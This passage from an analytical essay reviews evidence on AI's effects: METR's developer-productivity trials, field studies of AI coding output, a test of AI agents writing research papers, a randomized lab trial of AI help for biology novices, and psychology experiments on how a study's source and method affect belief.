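The most common objections limit how far the result applies but don't show that METR measured it wrongly. One is that only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. METR replied that those who had were slowed down by a similar amount, and that it saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. But those hours amount to about one working week, and people may need months to learn which jobs to give an AI.

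METR largely agreed with the objection about large, familiar projects. Developers were slowed more on tasks they knew well, and they said the AI lacked the unwritten knowledge they had built up over years. Becker and colleagues wrote that AI might greatly speed up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code. They also expected more reliable models to help even developers like those in the trial, which would make the finding out of date, as newer models did with the olympiad scores.

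The developers chose the tasks themselves, and METR asked them to split any that would take more than two hours, so the tasks are somewhat unrepresentative. The comparison is still fair for the tasks in the trial, because the developers chose them before they were randomly assigned. But the trial would miss much of AI's benefit if developers held back the tasks where it would help most, as many did in METR's next experiment.

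### Developers who refused to work without AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. The table shows how much AI changed the time per task, where a minus sign means time saved.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial (16) | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning (10) | −18% | −38% to +9% |
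| Second trial, new (47) | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new estimates suggest a speed-up, but both intervals include zero. In February 2026, METR said that the data were an unreliable signal and that it was changing the study's design.

More developers than before stayed out of the study because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made this worse. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer wrote about avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without.

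Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours without AI. AI makes no difference to eight of them but cuts the other two to half an hour each, saving three of the 20 hours, or 15%. If the developer keeps those two tasks out of a trial, even a perfectly run trial of the other eight will show no time saved.

Some developers also failed to finish tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. Others ran several AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) and did unrelated work while they waited, so they struggled to say how long each task had taken. METR thinks the estimates probably understate the benefit of AI. Based partly on conversations with developers, it also thinks they were gaining more from AI in early 2026 than a year before. That seems likely, but METR's first trial is the best-known reason not to rely on developers'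 own reports of how much AI helps them.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside analysis of the data, tried to account for the missing tasks and developers, which raised the estimated overall speed-up from 6% to 20%. The analyst chose assumptions that favour a large speed-up to see how much selection could matter, and doesn't offer 20% as a best guess.

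METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, and trials in which it sets the tasks. It could also assign each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI. This would prevent developers from holding back individual tasks, but even more of them might refuse to take part, because people who depend on a tool are less willing to join a comparison group that works without it.

### More code, but how much more software?

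Field studies avoid this problem by observing people who use AI as they please. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) each engineer completed. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, active developers were submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025.

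Some of that growth might have happened anyway. He and colleagues therefore compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Their preferred estimate is a 1.46-fold increase in output at April 2026 levels of AI use. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and most of the remaining gain came with continued use. If that pattern is general, METR's first trial may have been too short to capture much of the benefit.

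The size of the gain is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, and productive developers may use it more. Two other methods, which compare each new user only with people who hadn't started yet, put the average gain after adoption at about 14% and 18%, but neither estimate is statistically significant. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a gain that grows over time.

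The gain was about 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and 12% in older ones, though the 12% gain could be due to chance. He and colleagues see this as consistent with METR's slowdown because METR's projects were ten years old on average. But the newer repositories also used more modern technology, so age may not be the cause.

Counting pull requests has the weakness that METR had tried to avoid. He and colleagues checked whether developers were just splitting up their work, and found that the median request had grown from 35 lines to 61. This makes splitting unlikely, but it isn't good evidence of more useful work, because METR's developers had also written more lines with AI and had taken longer.

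The company's reviewers each had about twice as many pull requests to handle and couldn't keep up, so the share reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68%. The share of changes that developers later had to undo didn't rise, so there was no sudden drop in quality, but that figure wouldn't capture slower damage, such as code that becomes hard to maintain.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found a similar bottleneck among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of commits, or saved changes to the code, by 40%. The gain reached 140% with agents that work alongside the developer and 180% with agents that work on their own. But according to MIT Sloan, developers with AI started only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases. Although app stores received more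 new apps, Demirer and colleagues found no increase in total app use.

They explain this with a weak link: people still have to do some steps in which AI can't easily replace them. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, where zero would mean that neither can replace the other. If both have equal weight, a standard formula gives output as (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3), where A is AI effort and H is human effort, and both start at 1. Raising A by 180% while H stays the same increases output by only 24%. Even unlimited AI effort would increase it by no more than 26%. The equal weights are only an illustration, but the calculation shows how a huge rise in coding could lead to a modest rise in finished software.

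Neither field study shows that METR was wrong about its 16 developers, since both cover other people and mostly later tools. They also measure output, while METR measured how long a fixed task took. A developer could take longer on each task and still produce more code. Together, the studies make it hard to believe that AI still slows down most programmers, but the amount of code is a poor measure of how much people have gained.

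### Two research questions for AI agents

AI companies want their models to both write code and do research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can do research, using the questions behind two unpublished papers so that no agent could look up the answers. One question was about measuring and controlling personality-like traits in language models. The other was about building an alarm for when a model that makes predictions from tables of data becomes less accurate.

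The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each had to write a paper good enough for NeurIPS, and was given six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and computers for experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results. They gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering. They fixed crashed machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. But people had to repair a fault in the harness, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. Most of the colleagues the team surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors.

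The agents lacked judgment. They began with sensible ideas, some of them close to what the human researchers had first tried, but dropped them after small, weak experiments. The agent working on the alarm tested a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would. One human author called this a "proof by example" fallacy. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats instead of starting again, and both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

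Two papers are a very small sample. An agent that succeeded 30% of the time would fail twice in a row about half the time (0.7² = 0.49), and even one that succeeded 77% of the time would fail both times in about 5% of such tests. The scores alone are therefore weak evidence of how often agents would fail on other questions. The low marks and the repeated mistakes are stronger evidence. A further run on the alarm question, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and its own software, went wrong in much the same ways. The Carnegie Mellon test of AI-written papers is further evidence, though it relied on an AI judge.

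The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, had already answered the questions in their own way, and were also co-authors of the study. Kirgis and colleagues disclose this, and add that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. They published the reviews so that others could check them. Both papers also exceeded the conference's page limit, a problem unrelated to the graders' views on AI. A more serious gap is that no human researcher tried the same questions in six days, while the original authors had worked on them for months.

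The companies' claims are about somewhat different work. Kirgis and colleagues report that in July 2026 OpenAI said GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. OpenAI made the claim in a launch broadcast but not in the model's 81-page safety report. An agent that trains a model can usually measure whether the model is improving, whereas the agents in this study had to decide what would count as a good answer. The two rejections therefore don't refute OpenAI's claim, and Kirgis and colleagues accept that AI could speed up AI research even if it can't do projects like these.

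The study raises doubts about Anthropic's use of Claude's rising success in "open-ended" programming sessions as a sign of progress towards self-improvement, because a language model judges that success. In the study, the agents' own AI reviewer mostly gave a "weak reject" to papers that the human experts rejected outright, and an outside AI tool recommended accepting early drafts. AI graders were also too generous with the 2025 olympiad proofs, though such judges may still be right about which of two models is better.

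### Two METR results that seem to conflict

METR also publishes figures that people cite as evidence of fast progress. It estimates what it calls a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs to do tasks that the model fails half the time. The time horizon is about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models in the first trial, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out a year later.

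A model that succeeds at half of the tasks that take a developer an hour can still slow the developer down if it takes too long to use. Suppose a job takes 60 minutes by hand, and prompting, waiting and checking take 35 minutes. The job then takes 35 minutes if the AI succeeds, and 95 if it fails and the developer has to start over. The average is 65 minutes, five more than by hand.

The two measures also have different standards for success. A program scores most of the tasks used to measure the time horizon, while the developers in the trial had to satisfy the people who run their projects. Becker and colleagues had early evidence that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working alone, could often write the core of a solution for these projects but left out documentation or tests, or didn't follow the required style. METR (2025) lists an August 2025 research update on reconciling the two results.

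Readers can't justify trusting one of these results and dismissing the other by pointing to who produced them. The trial's four authors all worked on the original time-horizon paper too. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI, and METR has contributed to safety reports by OpenAI and Anthropic, as Willison noted when the trial came out. A reader who thinks these ties make METR too friendly to AI companies should distrust the time horizons but has no reason to distrust the slowdown. A reader who thinks METR wants to make AI look dangerous should also find the slowdown more believable, since it made AI look less capable.

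Differences in method can justify trusting one result more than the other. Readers interested in working programmers may prefer the trial because it used real jobs, and those comparing many models may prefer the time horizons. Clear public examples of people accepting one result and rejecting the other seem scarce. He and colleagues use both, citing the time horizons as evidence that the newer Claude models were a big advance and suggesting that the age of the code may help explain the slowdown in the trial.

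Some people also trust METR selectively by citing its figures while ignoring its warnings about them. *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) corrects posts that claimed the second trial had found an 18% boost in productivity. That figure comes from the ten returning developers, and METR had published it with a warning that the data were unreliable.

The blogger Goedecke accepted the slowdown although he hadn't expected it. In *METR's AI productivity study is really good*, he wrote that he often complains about AI studies but thought this one was better than most, partly because it tested up-to-date tools. This is only one person's account of his own reasons, but it fits the idea that a study's methods can change people's minds.

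METR's own staff may be another example. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, who typically said that AI had made their work between 1.4 and 2 times as valuable. METR's employees gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR leans towards thinking that they know how badly people misjudge these gains and have corrected for it. They may also have overcorrected, or do work that AI helps with less. They are also the most likely to trust METR, so it is unclear from their answers whether the method or the source persuaded them.

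## A laboratory trial of AI help for novices in biology

Much of the worry about AI and biological weapons concerns people with almost no training, unlike the expert programmers in METR's trial. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their safeguards because they could no longer rule out that their models would help novices develop weapons, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

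*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much AI helps novices in a real laboratory. Of those who could use AI, 5.2% completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. But so few people in either group succeeded that the trial could have missed a substantial benefit from AI.

### Safeguards as a precaution

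Saying that a danger can't be ruled out is a much weaker claim than saying that a model helps people make weapons. Anthropic's own tests show how it came to make the weaker claim. In 2024, it ran an experiment on basic laboratory procedures, giving some participants a version of Claude and the others only the internet. Último Segundo's *Anthropic bloqueia tentativas de criar armas biológicas com IA* (2026) reports that the experiment found no evidence that Claude helped.

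In a later test, participants had up to two days to write a hypothetical plan for obtaining biological weapons. Those who used Claude Opus 4 without its usual safeguards scored higher and made fewer serious mistakes. Anthropic then gave the model stricter safeguards, including programs that screen requests and answers. The company acknowledged that a real attempt would also require practical skill, materials and persistence, and described the danger as unlikely but severe.

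A trial that finds no benefit from AI can't refute a precaution like this, though it can make it look less urgent. Such a trial bears more directly on stronger claims, such as the statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in a 2026 essay that "renting a powerful AI gives intelligence to malicious (but otherwise average) people". Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, which quotes him, says that such warnings rest on limited evidence.

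### Eight weeks in the laboratory

Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none of whom had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to have access to AI and the internet, and 76 to have the internet alone. From June to August 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone towards set goals, without instructions on how to reach them.

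The trial had five tasks. The main outcome was success at all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Together, these represent the main stages of building a virus from its genetic sequence.

The AI group could use any of the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with the safety classifiers (programs that block dangerous requests and answers) turned off. All participants received four hours of training in using AI before they were randomly assigned to a group. The people who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from, and participants who dropped out counted as failures.

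The researchers registered the main outcome before the trial began. After the laboratory work had ended, they loosened the criterion for success at producing the virus. They didn't yet know who had been in which group, so they couldn't have used the change to favour either one.

### Who ran the trial and who paid

Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the trial. The two senior authors are Joe Torres, who works at Active Site, and Luca Righetti, who worked on the trial at METR. Righetti, writing for METR (2026), puts the cost at $1.9 million. The money came from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI developers, and from two philanthropic funders, Sentinel Bio and the Packard Foundation.

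The Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board, which authorised publication. The researchers consulted the funders about the design but say the funders had no authority over it. The researchers also thank employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other developers for help with design and operations. The trial was therefore organisationally but not fully financially independent of the developers.

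As with other tests of dangerous abilities, the developers had reasons to welcome either result. Registration and blind judging would have made it hard to bias the main result in either direction, and critics seem to have given the funding little attention.

### Four successes and five

The table shows the share of each group that succeeded, using figures from the paper and from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

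| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring out small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |

The percentages in the first row represent 4 of 77 people and 5 of 76. One more success in the AI group would have made the rates nearly equal, and two more would have put that group ahead. The successes also came from a few able people, so the result depends heavily on which group those people happened to be in. If success at assembling DNA had been unrelated to success at producing the virus, only about two people in each group would have managed both.

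The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times that of the internet group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. These data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the chance of success by three-quarters to more than doubling it.

The researchers had planned for much higher success rates, of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Their estimate was furthest off for the DNA task, which 18% of the internet group completed, rather than the expected 58.5%. They later calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of success, from 6.6% to about 12% of participants, a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. If AI had tripled the odds, the chance would have been 73%.

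The trial gives good evidence against a very large effect. With 4 successes among 77 people, the true success rate for novices like these with AI is probably between 2% and 13%, and is very unlikely to be near 40%.

### An analysis chosen afterwards

Because the main outcome was so uninformative, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which gives a range of plausible effects and their probabilities. They assumed that AI has related effects on the different tasks, so each task provides some information about the others, and they allowed for differences in skill between participants. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and about an 85% probability that the effect is positive.

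The researchers acknowledge that they chose this analysis after seeing the results. This makes it less trustworthy than a planned analysis, because researchers who have seen the data may unintentionally choose a flattering method from many reasonable ones. In this trial, the researchers had a good statistical reason for combining the tasks, and the other models they tried gave similar overall estimates. The 1.42 is a sensible best guess, but the interval includes no effect, and the estimate needs a new trial to confirm it.

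The planned comparisons of single tasks also need careful interpretation. The difference between groups on the cell-growing task just missed statistical significance among all participants (p = 0.059), but reached it among those who attended nearly every session (p = 0.025). The researchers tested four tasks separately without correcting for the number of tests. If AI made no difference and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one looking significant would still be up to 19%.

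The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 smaller steps within the tasks. The steps follow one another, so an early lead tends to carry through to the later ones, which makes this weaker evidence than 21 independent leads would be. The lead suggests that AI helped people get started, which could matter if they had more than eight weeks.

### Bad advice or inexperienced hands

Models do much better at biology tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) gave novices written and programming tasks, and AI access raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper describes this as 4.16 times as accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy was about 3.5 times as high. On one test, made up of longer virology tasks, novices with AI did no better than those without it.

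Even on a screen-based test of troubleshooting in virology, novices with AI scored 28%, well below the 55% to 61% that the latest models scored alone, Hindustan Times reports. Leading experts averaged 22%. In the laboratory, participants who used AI more heavily did no better at growing cells than those who used it less, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photo for a model to examine. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

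One explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, skills that people acquire by practice and can't easily put into words. Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* compares biology to plumbing and surgery, which people learn by working beside someone experienced. Instructions have been publicly available for decades, so on this view a model that makes them easier to find removes only a small obstacle.

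Researchers from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and RAND, a think tank, found a different explanation in the participants' notebooks and conversations with AI. In the DNA task, participants first had to choose the right materials from a list, which they could do on a computer. The original data suggested that 56 people in the AI group had chosen correctly. Only 12 of them completed the task, so the rest seemed to have failed in the lab.

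But many of the 56 had asked for several materials and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans report in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that only 29 used both the right materials and a suitable method in their last attempt. The success rate in the lab could therefore be as high as 41% (12 of 29) rather than 21% (12 of 56). The models had often given wrong advice, and the reanalysis found that models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes.

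This weakens the argument that inexperience alone held the novices back. It doesn't show how many would have succeeded with better advice, because, as the reanalysis acknowledges, people who chose the wrong materials might also have been worse at lab work. Even among the 29 who chose the right materials, more than half failed. A correct answer from a newer model would also help only if the novice asked the right question and followed the advice.

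In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak go further, arguing that the simplest route to misuse takes only basic laboratory skills, so society shouldn't rely on inexperience for protection. The trial gives their argument some support, since more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher, but the low success rate at assembling DNA counts against it. Hong and colleagues call the success rate for growing cells much higher than they had expected, though their planning figure for the task was 53%, almost exactly what they found.

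OpenAI has since moved its own testing a little closer to laboratory work. Its *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces 100 tasks in which AI agents interpret raw data from routine experiments. It still tests the agents alone, without a novice.

### Reassurance and its limits

The two senior authors emphasise different sides of the result. Torres told Hindustan Times that it should temper concerns about people with no scientific background. Righetti said nobody should dismiss the fact that some novices did produce a virus. In his post for METR, he also writes that the result led several people to lower their estimates of the current risk, and that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's real-world effect.

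The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others. Participants had a laboratory, materials and models without safety classifiers, which an attacker would have to obtain. They didn't have to join the separate tasks into one continuous process, and their virus was an easy one to make. But they had only eight weeks, couldn't ask anyone for advice and were students working for pay. A determined person might spend longer and learn to use AI better.

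Another objection is that novices are the wrong people to test. Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think-tank, told Hindustan Times that people with advanced degrees in biology might gain more from AI. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has studied Cold War weapons programmes, gave a reason that fits the trial: someone who needs a model's help can't tell when its advice is bad.

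The developers' more recent evidence mostly concerns trained people. Anthropic found that its models helped biologists with doctorates work faster and write better plans for complex virology experiments than they could with only the internet. Yet every plan contained a critical error that would have made the experiment fail. Último Segundo reports that in 2026 Anthropic stopped several scientists from using its models for research that could contribute to biological weapons. None of this contradicts the trial, which was about novices using older models.

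Some warnings have become stronger anyway. Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, told The Irish Times (*Artificial intelligence*, 2026) that the coming year might bring "a real societal-scale bioweapon incident". The article links such fears to advances in AI hacking. Those advances may be evidence that models are improving quickly, but not that novices can use them in a laboratory.

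### What would have changed people's minds

Unusually, researchers recorded what people expected from this trial before the results were known. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions). The median forecast was that 12% of novices would succeed without AI and 27% with it. The virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%, and the superforecasters came closest, at 8% and 16%.

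These forecasts weaken the common objection that the trial's models are now out of date. Anyone can still raise it, but it doesn't explain why people who had expected those same models to help were wrong.

Respondents also estimated the risk that people would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. Of the 65 who answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A small change is reasonable, since many such outbreaks would not involve novices or AI, and a trial with nine successes is weak evidence.

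Parry and colleagues then asked the forecasters how the results of a future trial would change their estimates of the risk. The median estimate would be 0.7% if 25% of participants succeeded with AI and 5% without, and 1.3% if half of the participants succeeded. The forecasters expected only 7% to succeed with AI in a repeat in 2026, so 25% would surprise most of them.

Risk optimists and pessimists could both commit to changing their views if a trial produced a certain result, though the survey doesn't divide people this way. An optimist could agree that a rise in novices' success rate from 5% to 20% would justify stronger safeguards. Righetti uses a gain of that size, 15 percentage points, as an example of a result that would matter for policy. A pessimist could agree to worry less about novices if current models failed to double their success rate in a trial large enough to detect a doubling.

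The second test would be much harder to run. Hong and colleagues aimed for a 90% chance of detecting the effect in their own trial. By that standard, detecting a rise from 5% to 20% would take about 80 people in each group, while detecting a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2% would take roughly 350. Even a trial that large couldn't satisfy a developer that keeps its safeguards until it can rule out any meaningful help. Righetti himself advises companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows that they need them.

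Active Site planned a follow-up for later in 2026 but doesn't seem to have published results yet. Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab, with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. If the lab runs trials of this kind, the developers will again help pay for evidence about their own models.

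## Experiments on how people judge a study's source and method

Readers who argued over Apple's papers saw the method, the result and the company's name together, so we can't tell from their comments which of these persuaded them. An experimenter can separate these influences by inventing a study and changing one part at a time. Psychologists and medical researchers have done this with studies of the death penalty and gun laws, and with drug trials. Nobody seems to have done it with a test of AI, so the findings may not apply exactly to AI.

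### The same method with different results

Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, recruited 48 undergraduates, some who supported capital punishment and some who opposed it. Each student read about two invented studies, one that seemed to show that the death penalty deters murder and one that seemed to show it doesn't.

One of the two studies followed murder rates over time, and the other compared neighbouring states with and without the death penalty. Either method could be paired with either result, so the experiment could test whether students' opinions of a method depended on whether they welcomed its result.

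Lord and colleagues found that students on both sides were more convinced by the results and procedures that supported their own view. After reading the same mixed evidence, both groups reported being surer of their beliefs than before.

In two experiments reported in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996), people spent longer on arguments that contradicted their beliefs, tried harder to refute them, and then judged them weaker. This doesn't require any dishonesty, because people who spend longer looking for faults will find more of them.

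The faults that biased readers find can also be real. Critics of Apple's puzzle study found that some of its puzzles were unsolvable, and Marcus, who defended the study, pointed out errors in Lawsen's comment on it. Biased readers can help catch errors as long as there are some on each side.

### Do people dig in?

The claim that mixed evidence drives people further apart has held up less well. The students had reported how much their views had changed, which isn't the same as measuring their views before and after. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) ran four studies and again found that people judged essays by whether they agreed with them. They also found polarization in the changes people reported in their views on capital punishment. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* distinguishes people who move from a moderate view to an extreme one from people who had no view and formed one. It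 counts only the move to an extreme as genuine polarization, which it found to be "real but infrequent".

Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash*, ran three larger experiments to test whether evidence against people's views strengthens those views. If it does, supporters of the death penalty should favor it more after seeing evidence against it. Guess and Coppock randomly assigned people to see evidence for a position, evidence against it or neither, and in some cases a mixture.

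The gun-control experiment tested 2,122 US participants in June 2016, shortly after a mass shooting in Orlando. Participants saw graphs from an invented article that linked strict gun laws to either fewer or more gun deaths and assaults. Among people who saw no evidence, 69% supported stricter laws. Support was 72% among those who saw evidence in favour, a difference that could be due to chance, and 62% among those who saw evidence against. On a broader index of opinions about gun policy, neither kind of evidence made a clear difference.

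Of the other two experiments, one used videos about the minimum wage and the other closely copied the 1979 procedure on the death penalty. The table gives results by political group, adjusted for people's earlier opinions and backgrounds, from the appendix to *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash*. The death-penalty figures show the effect of each report on a seven-point scale.

| What people were asked | Group | Effect of evidence in favour | Effect of evidence against |
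|---|---|---|---|
| What should the hourly minimum wage be? | Democrats | +$1.51 | −$1.38 |
| | Republicans | +$0.80 | −$1.05 |
| Does the death penalty reduce crime? | Liberals | +0.30 | −0.18 |
| | Conservatives | +0.11 | −0.50 |

Every group moved in the direction of the evidence, though the +0.11 shift could be due to chance. On the death penalty, both liberals and conservatives moved most when the evidence went against their side's usual view. That may be partly because they had more room to move that way.

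People changed their minds about the facts more than about the policy. Each report that the death penalty deters crime raised liberals' belief in deterrence by 0.30 points but their support for the death penalty by only 0.01. Similarly, someone can accept that Claude failed at the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with eight disks without changing their mind about whether language models reason.

These results are averages, and Guess and Coppock acknowledge that a few people could have hardened their views while most moved the other way. They saw one weak sign of this, among people who considered gun control unimportant, but it disappeared once they corrected for the number of comparisons.

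### Faulting a study and still learning from it

The two sets of findings are more compatible than they seem, because a reader can judge a study harshly for its result and still shift their own view towards that result.

Suppose a reader is 90% sure that a model can solve a certain kind of problem. A study then reports that it can't. Before seeing the result, the reader thought there was an 80% chance that the study was sound, in which case it would give the right answer. An unsound study would be equally likely to give either answer.

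The study could have reported a failure for two reasons. It could be sound and the model unable to solve the problems, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. Or it could be unsound and have reported a failure by chance, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. The reader should now put the probability that the study is sound at 0.08/0.18, or 44%. If the study had reported a success, that probability would have been 88%.

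In doing this, the reader has only followed the rules of probability, even though it looks like the bias that Lord and colleagues found. The reader's confidence in the model should also fall, from 90% to 50%. It would be a mistake to think less of the study and then ignore it, keeping that confidence at 90%.

Benoît and Dubra (2016) argue in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization* that even polarization is consistent with an unbiased evaluation of evidence. This makes it hard to accuse any particular reader of bias, because a capability proponent who doubts a negative study more than a positive one may simply have seen many good results. The source of the initial 90% still matters, since someone who got it from advertising would do the same arithmetic.

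### Changing only who paid

Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012), in *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, tested the effect of a study's source. They sent 503 internists, doctors who specialise in adult medicine, short summaries of trials of three invented drugs. According to NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), 269 took part.

The researchers randomly varied how rigorous each trial was. A rigorous trial might have more patients, fewer dropouts and a longer follow-up. They also randomly varied whether the summary named a drug company as the funder, named the US government's National Institutes of Health (NIH), or didn't mention funding.

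A highly rigorous trial, compared with one of medium rigour, roughly tripled the odds that a physician would be more willing to prescribe the drug. Industry funding roughly halved those odds compared with NIH funding. Method therefore mattered more than source in this experiment, at least across the range of good and bad trials the researchers had written.

Physicians also thought the trial was less rigorous when a company had paid for it, although the summary described the same methods. This makes it harder to sort public criticism into arguments about method and arguments about motive, because a critic may sincerely report a weakness in a study's design that they would have overlooked if someone else had funded it.

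Kesselheim told Medical Xpress (2012) that physicians marked down industry trials by similar amounts whether the trials were good or bad. This concerned him and his co-authors, who wrote that a trial's rigour, "not its funding disclosure, should be a primary determinant of its credibility" (quoted by the Petrie-Flom Center at Harvard, 2012).

The physicians can reasonably defend taking funding into account. Even when a summary describes a trial as randomised, readers can't tell from it whether the company ran five trials and published the best one. The funding source is evidence about such hidden faults. It should matter less when the researchers have registered their plans and published their data, but the experiment doesn't show whether physicians would have given it less weight in those cases.

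The participants knew that the trials were invented and that the experiment was about funding, as NEJM notes. This could have made them pay more attention to the funder than they would in a busy week at work. They also judged drug trials, where a company hopes for a good result. The closest equivalent in AI is a developer's announcement of its own scores. Apple's papers are less straightforward because Apple was reporting on other companies' models.

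A similar experiment on AI would be inexpensive. Researchers could write a summary of a puzzle test, attribute it at random to Apple, Anthropic or a university, and vary the number of attempts and the harness it describes. They could then ask machine-learning researchers how much they believe it. Recording each reader's view of AI beforehand would let them check whether sceptics and proponents respond to different factors.

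### Judging the experiment by its result

The sociologist Harry Collins thought the problem went beyond bias. In *Changing Order* (1985), he described what he called the experimenters' regress. Franklin's *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress* (1999) summarizes it as the view that "a correct outcome is one obtained with a good experimental apparatus", and that a good apparatus is one that gives the correct outcome. When nobody knows the correct outcome, there seems to be no independent way to judge either the apparatus or its result.

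Feiten's *Detecting Gravitational Radiation* summarises two cases that Collins contrasted. Researchers who build a laser can tell whether it works, because they know what a working laser does. But when the physicist Joseph Weber claimed around 1970 to have detected gravitational waves, nobody knew whether waves of that strength existed. Other physicists built detectors and found nothing, which meant that their detectors were bad if the waves were real and Weber's was bad if they weren't.

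Scientists can try to escape this circle through calibration, by testing an instrument on something already known. Physicists could give a detector a small electrical push and see whether it registered. Collins replies that this assumes an electrical push affects a detector as a gravitational wave does, and a determined defender can reject that assumption. According to Collins's page at Cardiff University, Weber could have held out for longer if he had rejected this kind of calibration. According to *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider* (Perovic, 2017), Collins concludes that scientists escape the circle only through agreement from outside the experiment.

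Allan Franklin, a physicist and philosopher of science, disagrees. He argues that Weber's critics won because they had better reasons. In his view, calibration is a reasonable strategy that lets physicists check their instruments independently of how they interpret the disputed result. A detector that registers electrical pushes might still miss a gravitational wave, but one that misses the pushes is less trustworthy. Physicists also had other reasons to doubt Weber's result, such as his unusual way of processing his data.

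The argument fits AI tests well. Someone who thinks that reasoning models can reason may take their collapse on Apple's puzzles as a sign that the test was bad, while a skeptic may take it as a sign that the test was good.

Apple's researchers could have calibrated their original River Crossing test by running a perfect solver through it. The solver would have failed at six pairs, and they would have found the impossible puzzles before publication. The Tsinghua group came closer to calibrating its measure, which did register new abilities in its distilled model.

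But Collins's reply also applies. A test that works on people or on a simple program may still mismeasure a language model, which can fail for other reasons, such as the answer format. Franklin seems right that this calls for more checks and doesn't make the checks worthless. Each check removes an excuse, and a defender who has to reject them all has a weaker case than one who rejects only one.

### Twenty-two people who disagreed about AI risk

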